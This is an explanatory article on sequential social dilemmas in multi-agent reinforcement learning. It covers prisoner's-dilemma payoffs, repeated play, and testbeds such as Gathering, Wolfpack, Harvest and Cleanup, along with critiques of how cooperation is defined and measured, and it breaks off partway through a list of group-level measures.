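# Sequential social dilemmas and multi-agent reinforcement learning testbeds descended from the prisoner's dilemma

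## Background: the prisoner's dilemma and agents that learn from reward

A sequential social dilemma is a game where agents that learn by trial and error face the conflict of the prisoner's dilemma. Each can gain by acting selfishly, or risks losing out if it cooperates and others don't, yet all do better if all cooperate. Most of these games take place in small simulated worlds resembling simple video games. Agents gather apples, hunt prey or clean a river, and no single action counts as cooperating; an agent is cooperative or selfish only through its behavior over hundreds of steps. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced the term in 2017. Researchers have since built a family of test environments around the idea, including Melting Pot, a suite that pairs trained agents with partners they have never met.

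The games combine the theory of the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from 1950, with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and receiving rewards.

### Three matrix games

In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor charge. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where both stay silent to the one where both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues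 play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the prison story for an audience of psychologists.

Game theorists drop the story and keep a table. In a matrix game each player makes one choice, without seeing the other's, and the table gives the payoffs. Silence becomes "cooperate" and confession becomes "defect". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use these numbers, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

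| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Four letters stand for the payoffs. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate, here 3, and P (punishment) when both defect, here 1. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff of 0, while the defector gets T, the temptation of 4. Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions, which they take from earlier work by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

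1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both

The prisoner's dilemma meets all four conditions. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 against 1) and beats being the sucker (3 against 0). It also meets the third condition, because two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average (4 + 0)/2 = 2 a game, which is less than 3. If T were 7, turn-taking would bring 3.5, and steady cooperation would no longer be the best the pair could do. Under the fourth condition, greed is present because 4 exceeds 3, and fear because 1 exceeds 0, so a player has a reason to defect whatever it expects the other to do.

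A single motive to defect is enough to create a dilemma, and the games Chicken and Stag Hunt each have only one. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving counts as cooperation, and the worst outcome is when neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can abandon the other and catch a hare alone.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
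|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

The motive for defecting affects what could restore cooperation. Trust is enough in Stag Hunt, because a player who is sure its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. Trust alone does not remove the incentive to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player certain of the other's cooperation still gets 4 by defecting but 3 by cooperating.

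Game theorists put the same point in terms of Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Leaving aside players who choose at random, Stag Hunt has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. In Chicken, again without random choice, the equilibria are the outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other does not.

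### Playing more than once

Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred rounds. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games whose end nobody can foresee. With a fixed number, the last round is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so both players should defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. This argument fails if the players never know which round is the last, because it starts from that round.

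Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability γ. The mathematics is much the same if the game never ends but a payoff one round away is worth only γ times as much as a payoff now. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. A player who always cooperates against it gets 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ). A player who always defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Always cooperating earns more when γ exceeds 1/3. Above that threshold, defecting every other round does no better than always cooperating, so a selfish player who gives moderate weight to future payoffs should cooperate.

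Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments whose results the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in the early 1980s. He invited game theorists to submit programs and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, and then won a second whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since slipped. It finished fourteenth of fifty in a mid-2000s tournament that closely copied Axelrod's set-up. It also copes badly with accidental wrong moves. One mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of alternating retaliation, and if mistakes keep happening, their average payoff over a long game falls to that of players choosing at random, which is 2 a round instead of 3 with the numbers above.

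Two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium when γ is large enough, but so are two players who always defect. More generally, the folk theorem implies that for any fraction between 0 and 1, a repeated dilemma with enough weight on the future has an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely, and the outcome depends on how the players choose or learn their strategies.

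Martin Nowak and Robert May found in 1992 that cooperation could survive without memory or strategy. Their model, which Complexity Explorables' *Prisoners Kaleidoscope* reproduces interactively, puts the players on a lattice. Each site holds a pure cooperator or a pure defector, who plays its neighbours and adds up the scores. In the next generation, the highest scorer in the neighbourhood takes over the site. Over a wide range of payoffs, cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely. The lattice only determines who plays whom. The players cannot move, and each encounter is still one choice from the same payoff table.

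### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent starts out knowing nothing about its task. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions from what it observes or remembers is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

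Here γ is the discount factor, which plays the same role as the continuation probability in the repeated dilemma. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value when γ = 0.99 and almost nothing when γ = 0.9.

Q-learning is one common way of doing this. The agent estimates the return that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it just received plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. If the environment stays the same and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, the estimates settle on the right values.

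That guarantee fails when the environment contains another learner. In 1994, Michael Littman proposed a setting for several learners in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A Markov game has a set of states, such as the possible arrangements of pieces on a board. At each step every player picks an action, and the actions together determine the next state (possibly with some randomness) and a reward for each player. A matrix game is the special case with a single state. Game theorists already had the idea, and in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* Littman describes the 1994 paper's contribution as bringing it to machine learning.

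Littman's example was soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two players move one square at a time or stand still, and a player who runs into the other loses the ball. A clever defender can block any predictable attack forever, so the attacker has to randomise. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Littman chose this restriction because it simplifies the mathematics, and acknowledged that it makes cooperation impossible to study.

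The easiest approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. This makes the environment non-stationary. As one agent's policy improves, the other's environment changes, and what the other has learned may no longer hold. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, trace the approach to work by Ming Tan in 1993 and note that it often fails to converge. Leibo and colleagues nevertheless chose it deliberately, because they wanted to see what social effects a given learning rule produces and regarded the changing environment as a real feature of the situation they were modelling.

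### Two learners in the repeated dilemma

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put Q-learning agents into the repeated game. Their simplest agent remembered only the last round, which had four possible outcomes (both players cooperated, both defected, or either one defected while the other cooperated). It had two possible moves after each outcome, so it stored everything it learned in eight numbers. Other versions remembered two or three rounds, or used a neural network that could in principle store features of the whole history.

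These agents did very well against tit-for-tat. With payoffs of T = 0.5, R = 0.3, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always defect when the discount factor is below 1/4, to alternate between defecting and cooperating when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate when it is higher. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996), the final report on the project that included these experiments, gives results for nineteen discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95. The agent with a one-round memory found the best reply in all hundred games at each one.

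Then the experimenters replaced tit-for-tat with a second learner. They set the discount factor at 0.95 to favour cooperation and ran each game for 300,000 rounds, but "clear cooperation seldom emerged", in Barto's words. Pairs that stored their estimates in a table cooperated more than pairs with neural networks, though some fell into loops in which one player regularly took advantage of the other. Reducing random exploration more slowly helped pairs cooperate. A player with a longer memory than its opponent had a slight edge, but pairs cooperated most when both players remembered a single round.

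The same problem arose without Q-learning or errors in the agents' estimates. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave two independent learners the exact gradient of their expected return, so neither had to estimate anything from experience. The pair still learned to defect with high probability. Foerster and colleagues point to such agents' known failure to account for each other's learning.

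The payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4 show how this can happen. Early in training, both agents act roughly at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time regardless, defecting earns an average of 2.5 a round and cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents therefore drift towards defection before either learns to respond in a way that makes cooperation more rewarding for the other. Tit-for-tat avoids this drift only because someone wrote its policy in advance.

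### Seven limits of the two-by-two game

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a lakeside property owner who decides each month how much fertiliser to put on the garden, after seeing what the neighbours did and how the lake responded. A four-cell payoff table can represent little of this. The environments researchers have built since 2017 remove some of the following limits and keep others.

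1. Cooperation is a single act. A player cooperates by choosing the move of that name, whereas the lakeside owner does it through months of gardening, and more in some months than in others.
2. The designer supplies the two labels. Nobody has to work out which behaviour counts as cooperative, or learn how to carry it out.
3. The players know the payoffs and see everything. Sandholm and Crites's agents did have to discover the payoffs by playing, but even they saw each of their partner's moves without error.
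4. There are two players and they are interchangeable. Swap them and the table stays the same.
5. All agree on one cooperative outcome. The condition 2R > T + S rules out turn-taking as a rival to it, and the players never have to bargain over which form of cooperation to adopt or who gets the larger share.
6. The rules leave no room for punishment, property or agreements. Barto lists what the game forbids: negotiation beforehand, binding commitments, enforced threats and transfers of payoff. Repetition lets a player punish, but only by defecting, which in a larger group would hurt the innocent as well.
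7. The partner is always of a familiar kind. Sandholm and Crites's agents faced tit-for-tat or the learner they had trained with. Tournament programs did meet strangers, though from a predictable crowd. The designer of Adaptive Pavlov, which won one of the revival tournaments of the mid-2000s, guessed which well-known strategies others would submit, spent the first six rounds identifying the opponent, and then played the best reply to it.

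## Cooperation as a property of a policy: the definition of a sequential social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues applied the terms "cooperate" and "defect", which name moves in the prisoner's dilemma, to policies. This removes the first of the seven limits, cooperation as a single act, but it requires deciding which policies count as cooperating and which as defecting.

### The definition

The definition starts from a Markov game with two players, each of whom sees only part of the state. Let V(a, b) be the discounted return that a player with policy a can expect against a player with policy b, starting from a given state. For a cooperative policy c and a defecting policy d, the four payoffs are:

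- R = V(c, c)
- P = V(d, d)
- S = V(c, d)
- T = V(d, c)

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two disjoint sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. The game qualifies if there are states from which R, P, S and T satisfy the four conditions for a social dilemma in a matrix game.

The two sets need not cover every policy. The researcher picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative and policies above the upper one as defecting. If the thresholds were 5 and 20 per cent, a policy that attacks on 10 per cent of its steps would belong to neither set. Leibo and colleagues leave this gap because cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree. But the payoff table has only two rows and two columns, so differences of degree play no part in the analysis once the policies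 are sorted.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, treat cooperativeness as a matter of degree. In their definition, any two policies can serve as cooperator and defector as long as one is more cooperative than the other. The payoffs must show both greed and fear, so only prisoner's dilemmas qualify. They trained one cooperative and one defecting policy, then blended the two in eleven proportions, on a scale from 0 (defecting) to 1 (cooperative). The players' combined reward rose when both became more cooperative, but either player could gain by becoming less cooperative while the other stayed the same. The scale only ranks policies, so one at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3 but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

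The 2017 equations also assume that both players have the same R, P, S and T, so the players are interchangeable, as in the matrix game. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) keeps the definition but gives each player its own four payoffs. In one of its examples, a prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both prisoners stay silent, the first-time offender serves one year and the repeat offender serves six. Each of them faces a prisoner's dilemma, but if only the repeat offender confesses, that prisoner still serves five years and the betrayed partner only three.

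### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues built two games to test the definition. In Gathering, two players move around a small map and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed number of frames after it is collected. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" a player, who then disappears from the map for a set time. Tagging brings neither player any reward or penalty, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

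A player sees a window of coloured squares that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. The player has eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of estimates in Q-learning. The network took the agent's current view as input and produced one estimate for each of the eight actions. It was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent acted at random on every step at first, and on 10 per cent of steps by the end. It learned from a store of 100,000 past steps, in which new experience constantly replaced old. The discount factor was 0.99, and training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

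The experimenters varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed off the map. They measured aggression as the number of beam firings divided by the time during which both players were on the map. Agents fired more often if they had trained with scarcer apples or longer removals. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

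### From episodes to a payoff table

Nobody can read R, P, S and T off the rules of Gathering, because they depend on how the players behave over a thousand steps. Leibo and colleagues estimated them by playing trained policies against one another. The result is an empirical payoff matrix, and the procedure for Gathering went as follows:

1. Train pairs of agents in many versions of the game, with different settings for apple regrowth and removal time.
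2. Put the policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals in the cooperative set, and the policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals in the defecting set.
3. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for player 1, and one of each for player 2.
4. Choose a version of the game to measure, and let the drawn policies play each other in it.
5. Enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
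6. Repeat with new draws, averaging as the numbers come in, until the cells settle. Then check the four conditions.

The second step sorted policies by the conditions in which they were trained. This was justified because, judging by beam use, the first group of game versions had produced peaceful agents and the second group aggressive ones.

Some versions of Gathering were not social dilemmas, because mutual cooperation failed to beat mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. Most of the rest were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple, and fear came from the danger of being removed. Two aggressive players tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time, which is why P exceeds S.

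Policies that never trained together can play badly against each other, which may distort the payoffs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward independent learners lose when paired with a partner from a training run that differed only in its random seed. In a laser tag game, where each tag scored a point, the average loss ranged from 34.2 per cent on a small map to 71.7 per cent on a larger one. In a game with apples and no tagging, it was 0.3 per cent. Gathering as Leibo and colleagues designed it has both apples and tagging, so none of these figures applies to it directly, but a low payoff in one cell of its payoff matrix could partly reflect an unfamiliar opponent.

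### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of the prey, called the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf receives more if both are within the radius than a wolf that captures the prey alone. Leibo and colleagues explain the larger reward by supposing that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one.

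The behavioural measure here is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. It is 0 if both wolves are always present and 1 if the capturing wolf is always alone. Raising either the capture radius or the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward made the wolves hunt together more often.

The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In one, they found each other first and then hunted the prey together. In the other, a wolf that found the prey waited beside it until its partner arrived. The measure counts both as cooperation, and a two-by-two table would not distinguish them.

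To build the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from versions of the game with a large radius and bonus, and defecting policies from versions with a small radius and bonus. Depending on the settings, the resulting matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken.

### Larger networks defect more in one game and less in the other

Network size affected agents' behavior differently in Gathering and Wolfpack, although both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma and would look the same to an analyst who saw only the payoff tables. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with two sizes of network. In Gathering, agents with larger networks were more aggressive, and *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work, adds that this held however scarce the apples were. In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks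 hunted alone less often.

The explanation is that a larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, and the harder behaviour is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A peaceful gatherer only needs to find apples and can almost ignore the other player, while an aggressive one has to track a moving rival, line up the beam and hit twice. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only needs to find the prey, while a cooperative wolf must also take account of where its partner is.

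Network size plays no role in a matrix game, where neither move takes skill. Changing the game's four payoffs can make defection more or less attractive, but not harder to carry out. Leibo and colleagues consider this the main reason to accept the extra complexity of a sequential model. They write that the matrix game would be preferable if the sequential model merely reproduced its conclusions in a more realistic setting.

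In both games, agents that learned from a store of a million steps defected less than agents with the usual 100,000. In Gathering, according to Leibo and colleagues, the extra experience of the other player helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

### Why more patient agents defected more

Agents that gave more weight to later rewards (a higher discount factor) defected more readily in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a higher discount factor usually favors cooperation instead, because a player who defects against tit-for-tat gains a higher reward at first but loses reward in later rounds.

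In Gathering, the timing is reversed. Aiming at a rival takes time that could be spent collecting apples, and the reward comes only after the rival has gone. Suppose tagging a rival means collecting one fewer apple now but three more twenty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those three apples are worth 3 × 0.99²⁰, or about 2.5, which is more than the apple given up. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth less than 0.4, so tagging is not worthwhile. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents had nothing to gain from tagging and did not learn to do it.

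The usual lesson that patience favours cooperation also requires a partner who will reward cooperation later. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learning agents build a reputation by cooperating. A higher discount factor markedly increased cooperation in this model because the benefits of a good reputation arrive late. Patience can therefore favour either cooperation or defection, depending on which one gives up immediate reward for a larger reward later.

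Leibo and colleagues offer that explanation only for Gathering, and it does not fit Wolfpack. Waiting beside the prey for a partner also looks like an investment, so wolves with a higher discount factor should have hunted together more, but they hunted together less. A high discount factor may make the returns harder to estimate and so hamper whichever behaviour needs more coordination, but the experiments do not test this.

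### One game, two payoff tables

The payoffs in an empirical matrix depend on the chosen policies as well as on the game. Invented numbers for a game like Gathering illustrate how much the choice of policies can matter.

For example, a cooperative policy, the grazer, could collect apples, never fire and ignore the other player, while a defecting policy, the raider, could tag the other player whenever possible and collect apples in between. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with 3 each for two grazers and 1 each for two raiders. When a grazer meets a raider, the grazer spends most of the episode off the map and gets 0, while the raider gets 4.

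We can replace the grazer with a dodger, which also never fires but moves out of the way when the other player turns towards it. Two dodgers still get 3 each. Against a raider, a dodger stays on the map most of the time and gets 2, which leaves 3.5 for the raider.

| Cooperative policy | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grazer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
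| Dodger | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | yes | no | Chicken |

Both rows meet the conditions for a social dilemma. In the second, twice R is 6 and T + S is 5.5, so steady cooperation still earns more than taking turns at raiding. The map, the rewards and the raider are the same in both rows, and P cannot change because it is the payoff when both players raid. But a player who expects to meet a raider should raid in the first row, where that brings 1 instead of 0, and keep dodging in the second, where raiding would bring 1 instead of 2.

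Counting beam firings cannot determine which row describes the game, because grazers and dodgers both fire zero times and any threshold puts them in the same set. The definition does not specify whether every pair of policies from the two sets must satisfy the conditions or whether one pair is enough. Averaging over many draws can hide the difference between grazers and dodgers. If half the cooperative policies were grazers and half dodgers, the average S would be 1, equal to P, and the table would describe neither kind of agent. Dodging is a realistic possibility in Gathering, since agents with more stored experience learned to dodge better.

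The term "prisoner's dilemma" is therefore safer to apply to a game together with two sets of policies than to the game alone. The formal definition includes the policies, but everyday descriptions of Gathering as "a prisoner's dilemma" leave them out.

### The researcher still supplies the labels

In a sequential social dilemma, the researcher chooses the behavioural measure, the thresholds and the conditions that produce each set of policies. A critic can say that the designer still decides which policies are labelled cooperative or defecting, as in a matrix game, but less visibly. These labels can be misleading. In Gathering, where aggression is measured by beam use, an agent that fires only at players who attacked first would count as aggressive if it met enough attackers.

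Part of the reply is that calling a set of policies cooperative does not make R exceed P, and in some versions of Gathering R did not exceed P. The agents also have to discover the behaviours, which players of a matrix game do not have to do.

Other researchers have tried to derive the labels from something more general than beam counts. Wang and colleagues object that altering the environment to produce cooperators and defectors requires understanding it thoroughly and having access to its code, so they alter the rewards instead. Each agent trains on its own reward plus a fraction of the other's. A fraction of 0 produces a selfish policy, and larger fractions produce more cooperative ones. The method works the same way whether the selfish act is firing a beam or taking fruit the other player prefers.

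In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) define cooperation by returns rather than behavioural measures, calling a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' returns. A game is a social dilemma if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium, meaning a player can always gain by exploiting a partner who is committed to cooperating.

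If no pair can collect more than 6 in the invented game, this definition counts both grazers and dodgers as cooperative. The game is a dilemma in either case, because a raider can exploit both, so the choice between the two rows of the table no longer matters. The drawback is that Stag Hunt no longer counts as a social dilemma, because two cooperators there are in equilibrium. The definition still covers greed as a motive, but not fear on its own.

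Defining cooperation as maximising the sum of the returns is also a value judgement. Lerer and Peysakhovich consider this choice natural for the symmetric games they study, but point out that people often care about how a total is shared. The choice would be harder to defend for players as unequal as the two prisoners of Demir and colleagues.

### The agents had no memory

A policy in the 2017 experiments maps the current view to an action. An agent that had been off the map ten steps earlier had no record of which agent had removed it, unless something still in view revealed this. It could not play tit-for-tat, and its partner had no reason to expect retaliation or a returned favour. On this view, the experiments left out what makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and selfish agents unsurprisingly fought over scarce apples.

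Lerer and Peysakhovich state formally that a policy can reward past cooperation only if it has information about what happened earlier. In the two games they used, a single frame does not contain that information, so agents without memory cannot sustain cooperation with a partner who would exploit them.

But memory alone would not have been enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich show that even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round, learning can lead more readily to permanent defection than to strategies that maintain cooperation. Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners remembered up to three rounds and still seldom showed clear cooperation.

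Leibo and colleagues compare their agents' learning to habit formation in animals, and limit their claims to whatever part of cooperation arises by habit rather than deliberate reciprocity. Even without memory, an agent can react to its partner to some extent. A wolf can see its partner approaching and wait, but a player in a matrix game cannot, because both players choose at once.

The objection does limit what the experiments can support. They show how environment and network size affect agents that respond only to what they currently observe, but because none of these agents could reciprocate, the experiments do not show that patience undermines cooperation among agents that can.

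### Difficulty of learning and incentive to defect

The result on network size is open to a different criticism. If small networks hunt alone in Wolfpack because hunting together is too hard for them, they are failing from lack of skill, and calling this defection suggests a selfish motive. An observer who sees only the rate of lone captures cannot tell lack of skill from selfishness. A critic would therefore call difficulty of learning a confound, an uncontrolled factor that could produce the same behaviour as the incentive under study.

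Leibo and colleagues treat the effect of learning difficulty on cooperation as a finding, one that a model with perfectly skilled agents would miss. Like artificial agents, people and animals have to learn how to cooperate while they are deciding whether to, and one option can be much harder to carry out than the other. An agent may be unable to learn effective cooperation because its partner always defects. Two agents may need to solve a coordination problem, such as who stands aside in a narrow corridor, before they can cooperate at all. Blocking a rival's way can take just as much coordination.

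Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, kept the rewards fixed and varied the difficulty. Their game is a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid with two agents, a stag and two plants. The agents get 25 each if they reach the stag together, but an agent that reaches it alone gets −1. A plant is worth 2. The game ends when both agents have received a reward. The agents learned independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts a policy directly and limits the size of each change.

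The eight versions differed in whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random. When the stag came towards them, pairs learned to hunt it most of the time. When it moved at random, pairs in three of the four versions settled on plants and earned a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. Twelve times as many rounds of training, with a search for better learning settings, did not help.

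Yasir and colleagues then trained new pairs in two stages. For the first half of training plants were worth nothing and each step cost half a point, so hunting was the only sensible thing to do. For the second half the original rewards returned. These pairs kept hunting and earned far more than the foragers. With hunters as the cooperative set and foragers as the defecting set, the payoffs in one of the three difficult versions were, for the first player:

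| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 15.29 | 0.49 |
| Forage | 2.02 | 1.98 |

This is a Stag Hunt because there is fear (1.98 is more than 0.49) but no greed (2.02 is less than 15.29). Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one for a player unsure of its partner, which they take to be foraging. Their results do not support treating foraging as risk-dominant, because hunting has a higher average payoff once the partner hunts more than about one time in ten. Fear is therefore a weak reason to forage for a pair that already knows how to hunt.

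Another of their experiments points more directly to difficulty. They trained a single controller that moved both agents and maximised the sum of their rewards. This removed any reason for distrust or defection, but the controller still did poorly in the same three versions. The comparison is imperfect because the controller learned erratically, and its results varied widely between runs even in the easiest version. Still, the experiment shows that pairs can end up foraging without any conflict of interest, so foraging is poor evidence of fear.

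The same control would help with Wolfpack. If a single controller with a small network also failed to bring both of its wolves to the prey, lone hunting by small networks would be weak evidence about incentives. Without such a test, the results on network size support a claim about which behaviours these learners acquire, but not the claim that larger networks are more selfish in one game and more generous in another.

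Difficulty can even make a game look like a dilemma when it isn't one. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game from the Melting Pot suite. A red mushroom gives its eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five players, so the eater receives 0.4. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. The game looks like a conflict between private gain and the common good, and agents trained with PPO in the full group behaved as if it were one, eating almost only red mushrooms.

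The agents eating red mushrooms would have earned more over a whole episode by eating green ones. Eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, and an agent also receives a share of the reward when others eat those. This extra reward arrives so long after the act that PPO did not connect the two. Willis and colleagues got agents to learn the connection by first training them alone, when the eater receives a green mushroom's full reward of 2, and then adding the other players one at a time. When the researchers also made the agents share their rewards, a standard remedy for selfishness, the group did slightly worse.

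## Dilemmas among many players: shared resources and public goods

Gathering and Wolfpack have two players each, whereas a fishery or an irrigation system can have hundreds of users. The prisoner's dilemma is hard to extend to groups of that size, because its payoff table needs another dimension for every extra player.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) divide many-player dilemmas into two kinds, following earlier work. In a commons dilemma, each person is tempted to deplete a shared resource, so cooperating means holding back. In a public goods dilemma, people cooperate by giving something up to supply a good that everyone shares. DeepMind researchers built a game for each, Harvest for the commons and Cleanup for public goods, and both have become standard tests.

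### Harvest

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which players walk around a map and collect apples worth 1 each. At each step, an empty spot may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. If none remain, the spot stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Hughes and colleagues adjusted the regrowth probabilities in 2018. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast versions of such games, uses lower probabilities than either earlier version.

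| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the original game, an apple regrows after 10 steps on average in a spot with five apples around it, and after 100 steps in a spot with one. In SocialJax, regrowth in a spot with one apple nearby takes 1,000 steps on average, so eating all but one of the apples in a patch is almost as bad as eating them all.

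The player who takes an apple gets all of it but bears only part of the resulting loss. Suppose taking the last apple in a patch prevents six more from growing later. A lone harvester would lose 6 to gain 1 and should leave the apple alone. If twelve players share the patch equally, whoever takes the apple gains 1 and loses only 0.5.

Willis and colleagues found a threshold of this sort in Melting Pot's version of the game. They trained one agent by itself and then added others to the same map. With two to four agents, the group sustained its harvests in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate every apple and nothing grew back. They attributed the collapse to each agent bearing a smaller share of the damage as the group grew. But seven agents also strip the same trees faster than four do, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

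### Cleanup

In Cleanup, apples in an orchard grow faster when a separate river is cleaner. In the five-player 2018 version, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water, and at that level no apples grow. Agents remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they must leave the orchard to use it. Each episode starts with the river just past the 40 per cent limit, so nobody earns any reward until somebody cleans.

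The paper's appendix gives the game's growth probability as 0.125x, where x is the river's saturation with waste, so growth would be most likely when the river is dirtiest. The main text describes the opposite, which would fit 0.125(1 − x).

Hughes and colleagues also gave players in both games a beam for fining each other. A hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish only by defecting, but here they can fine one chosen player without affecting the apples.

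The burden of cooperating is shared less evenly in Cleanup than in a game of restraint. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, contrasts Cleanup, where some agents do the cleaning and everyone benefits, with Gathering, where every agent faces the same temptation. An agent that moves at random through Harvest eats apples from the start and has to learn restraint later, whereas in Cleanup it may have to clean for many steps in a row before any apples appear. An empty orchard may therefore mean that agents are free-riding or that they have never discovered what cleaning does. Willis and colleagues tuned their learning method on an easier version of Cleanup, in which any cleaning brings some growth.

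### Four measures of a group

Rising reward is a sign of progress for a single learner, but agents in a commons can become better at harvesting while their total harvest shrinks, so Perolat and colleagues track four measures of the whole group. For an episode of T steps with N agents, let Rᵢ be agent i's total reward, tᵢ the average time step at which it collects reward, and bᵢ the number of steps it spends off the map after another agent tags it.

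- Efficiency is the group's reward per step: U = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T
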